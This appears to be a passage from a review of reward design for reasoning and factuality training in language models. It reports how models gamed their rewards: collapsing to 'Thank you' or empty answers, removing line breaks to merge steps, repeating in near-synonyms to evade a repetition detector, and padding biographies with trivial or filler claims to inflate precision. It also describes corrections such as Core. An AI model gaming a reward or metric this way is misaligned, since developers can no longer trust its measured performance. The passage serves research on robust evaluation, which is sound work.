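Adding a step can never raise the minimum, so training only on the minimum encourages very short answers. In every experiment that used process scores alone, the model eventually gave answers such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. This happened at training step 270 in the run that Cheng and colleagues describe in detail. The accuracies above come from the best version saved during training, so they don't show this decline. Cheng and colleagues explain that the process reward model scores text in order, so the score for a harmless opening can't reflect that nothing follows it. Rewarding correct answers on about 800 of the 8,000 problems prevented the failure.

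The model also learned to reduce the number of steps without changing their content. The program that divided answers into steps treated every double line break as a boundary. One version of the algorithm subtracted the average step score of other answers once for each step, so an answer with more steps lost more. The model stopped using double line breaks, which made the whole answer a single step, however long it was. Cheng and colleagues corrected the bias by basing the comparison on tokens and a fixed maximum length, so the number of line breaks no longer mattered.

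Repetition returned in a run that combined both kinds of reward and doubled the process scores. At step 361, some long and highly repetitive answers began to pass the check for correctness, and training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried withholding the success reward from such answers, using a program that measured how much text was repeated word for word. The model then learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the program did not detect. The minimum gives no extra credit for repeating a good step, but it doesn't penalise it either.

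### Claims as the unit of account

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) applies step scores to facts instead of mathematics. It splits a model's reasoning into sentences, has a language model judge whether the available evidence supports each one, and combines these scores with a reward for the correct answer. Other methods divide the text further, into claims each containing one piece of information. A program extracts the claims, checks them against an encyclopedia or search results, and reports factual precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports.

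A writer who knows which claims are likely to be true can raise precision, the share of claims that are true, by splitting or repeating only those claims. Splitting every claim in two need not change precision. Suppose a biography contains ten claims, five of them true. Splitting one true claim into three makes seven of twelve claims true, which raises precision from 50 to 58 percent. Adding ten paraphrases of "she is a person" to the original biography raises it to 75 percent.

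Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested in *Core* how far such tricks can raise a score. They trained two language models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and the much older and weaker GPT-2, to write biographies made up of trivial statements or repeated easy facts. The table shows the biographies' factual precision on FActScore, a widely used measure, with and without the paper's proposed correction.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
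|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 scored far higher with trivial statements than Mistral did with ordinary biographies. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, presumably because a model has to produce at least one correct fact about a person before it can repeat it. Both models learned from examples of bad writing, not from the score, so the experiment shows that a high score is easy to reach but not that reinforcement learning would lead to the same tricks.

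Core selects claims before the program checks them. It never selects two claims if one implies the other, so a paraphrase adds nothing. It also gives each claim a weight of −log P, where P is the claim's estimated probability given only statements that are true of almost anyone, such as that the person exists or breathes. A trivial claim has a probability near 1 and therefore a weight near zero. Core then looks for the set of claims that meets the first rule and has the highest total weight.

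The weights also reduce the advantage of splitting claims. If every claim had the same weight, Core would select the finest pieces because there are more of them. With −log P, two independent claims have the same total weight as the single claim that combines them, the same additive property that left total mass unchanged by cutting. Core keeps the combined claim if it is less probable than the product of its parts' probabilities. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a text stating that a coin landed both heads and tails. Checking the two halves separately would give a score of 50 percent, since one of them must be true, but Core keeps the impossible combination and gives zero.

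However, the final score is still the share of selected claims that the evidence supports. If a model splits a true claim into two true sentences and the program never recombines them, both can count because neither implies the other. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Core doesn't prevent every way of inflating the score and that it relies on other models to judge whether one claim implies another.

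### Training on the number of supported claims

A model that trains on precision alone can make one safe claim and stop, so a designer may want to reward detail as well. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) proposes a reward that does both. If an answer contains T claims and the evidence supports S of them, the reward is

S/(1 + T) + λ₁ log(1 + S) + λ₂ · relevance

Another language model judges relevance, and the designer chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂. The logarithm grows more slowly as S increases, but it has no upper limit.

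Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that the first term also favours longer answers, even when λ₁ is zero, as it is in the published code. If the evidence supports four of five claims, the term is 4/6, or 0.67. If the model splits every claim in two and the evidence supports eight of ten, the term rises to 8/11, or 0.73. The term therefore still rewards splitting, but the gain is much smaller than with a sum and can't take the term above the precision of 0.8.

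This term doesn't distinguish relevant claims from irrelevant ones. For an answer with 10 supported claims out of 25, one more supported claim raises the term from 0.385 to 0.407, whatever the claim is about. Amatya and colleagues use "filler claim" to mean a true claim that doesn't address the prompt. In the biographies they examined, answers with more filler claims received higher rewards on average, because the relevance term was too weak to offset the first term.

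Amatya and colleagues repeated the training for this method and four others, starting each from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Of the biographies from the model trained on this reward, 36 percent contained filler, which they present as a case of the model exploiting its reward. Their other figures make that less certain. Filler appeared in 36 to 46 percent of biographies for every method that produced long ones, so this model was at the low end of the range. It also made fewer claims per biography than the starting model, 25.4 compared with 27.6. The reward gives credit for filler, but this run doesn't show that training increased it. The run was only a tenth as long as the original, so a longer one might have had a different result.

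None of the five methods improved substantially on the untrained model. FAITH, a method designed around short answers, had the highest precision on biographies, at 37.4 percent compared with 35.1 percent for the untrained model. But it averaged only 0.6 claims per biography, of which 0.4 were supported, while the untrained model supplied 12 supported claims. FAITH's answers scored well partly because they contained so little, as "Thank you" did under the minimum rule.

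Amatya and colleagues also report a score that accounts for detail by combining precision with min(1, S/K), where S is the number of supported claims and K is 20 for biographies. Credit for detail stops at twenty supported claims, which limits the gain from padding. But a model with ten good claims could still gain credit by adding ten repetitions or filler claims, since the program that extracts and checks claims counts both. Removing claims that another language model judged irrelevant lowered precision on biographies by 4 to 7 percentage points for methods that wrote at length. The true reduction may be smaller, because two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with only 55 percent of the removals.

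The number of claims extracted from a text can also vary from one run to the next. When Amatya and colleagues ran the extraction program twice on the same set of answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. A reward based on such a count can therefore change even if the text stays the same.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures recall with a unit of counting that the model can't change. Recall is the share of facts the answer includes from an ideal list of all the correct and relevant facts a good answer should contain. If the list has ten facts and an answer includes five, recall is 50 percent, however often the answer repeats them. Splitting a claim or adding true remarks about something else doesn't raise recall either. The method still measures precision over the claims the model makes, so safe filler can raise that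 part of the score.

The ideal list isn't available in practice, so the method uses a checklist based on verified facts that the original model could already express. A relevant fact missing from the checklist would not increase recall, even if the trained model stated it correctly.
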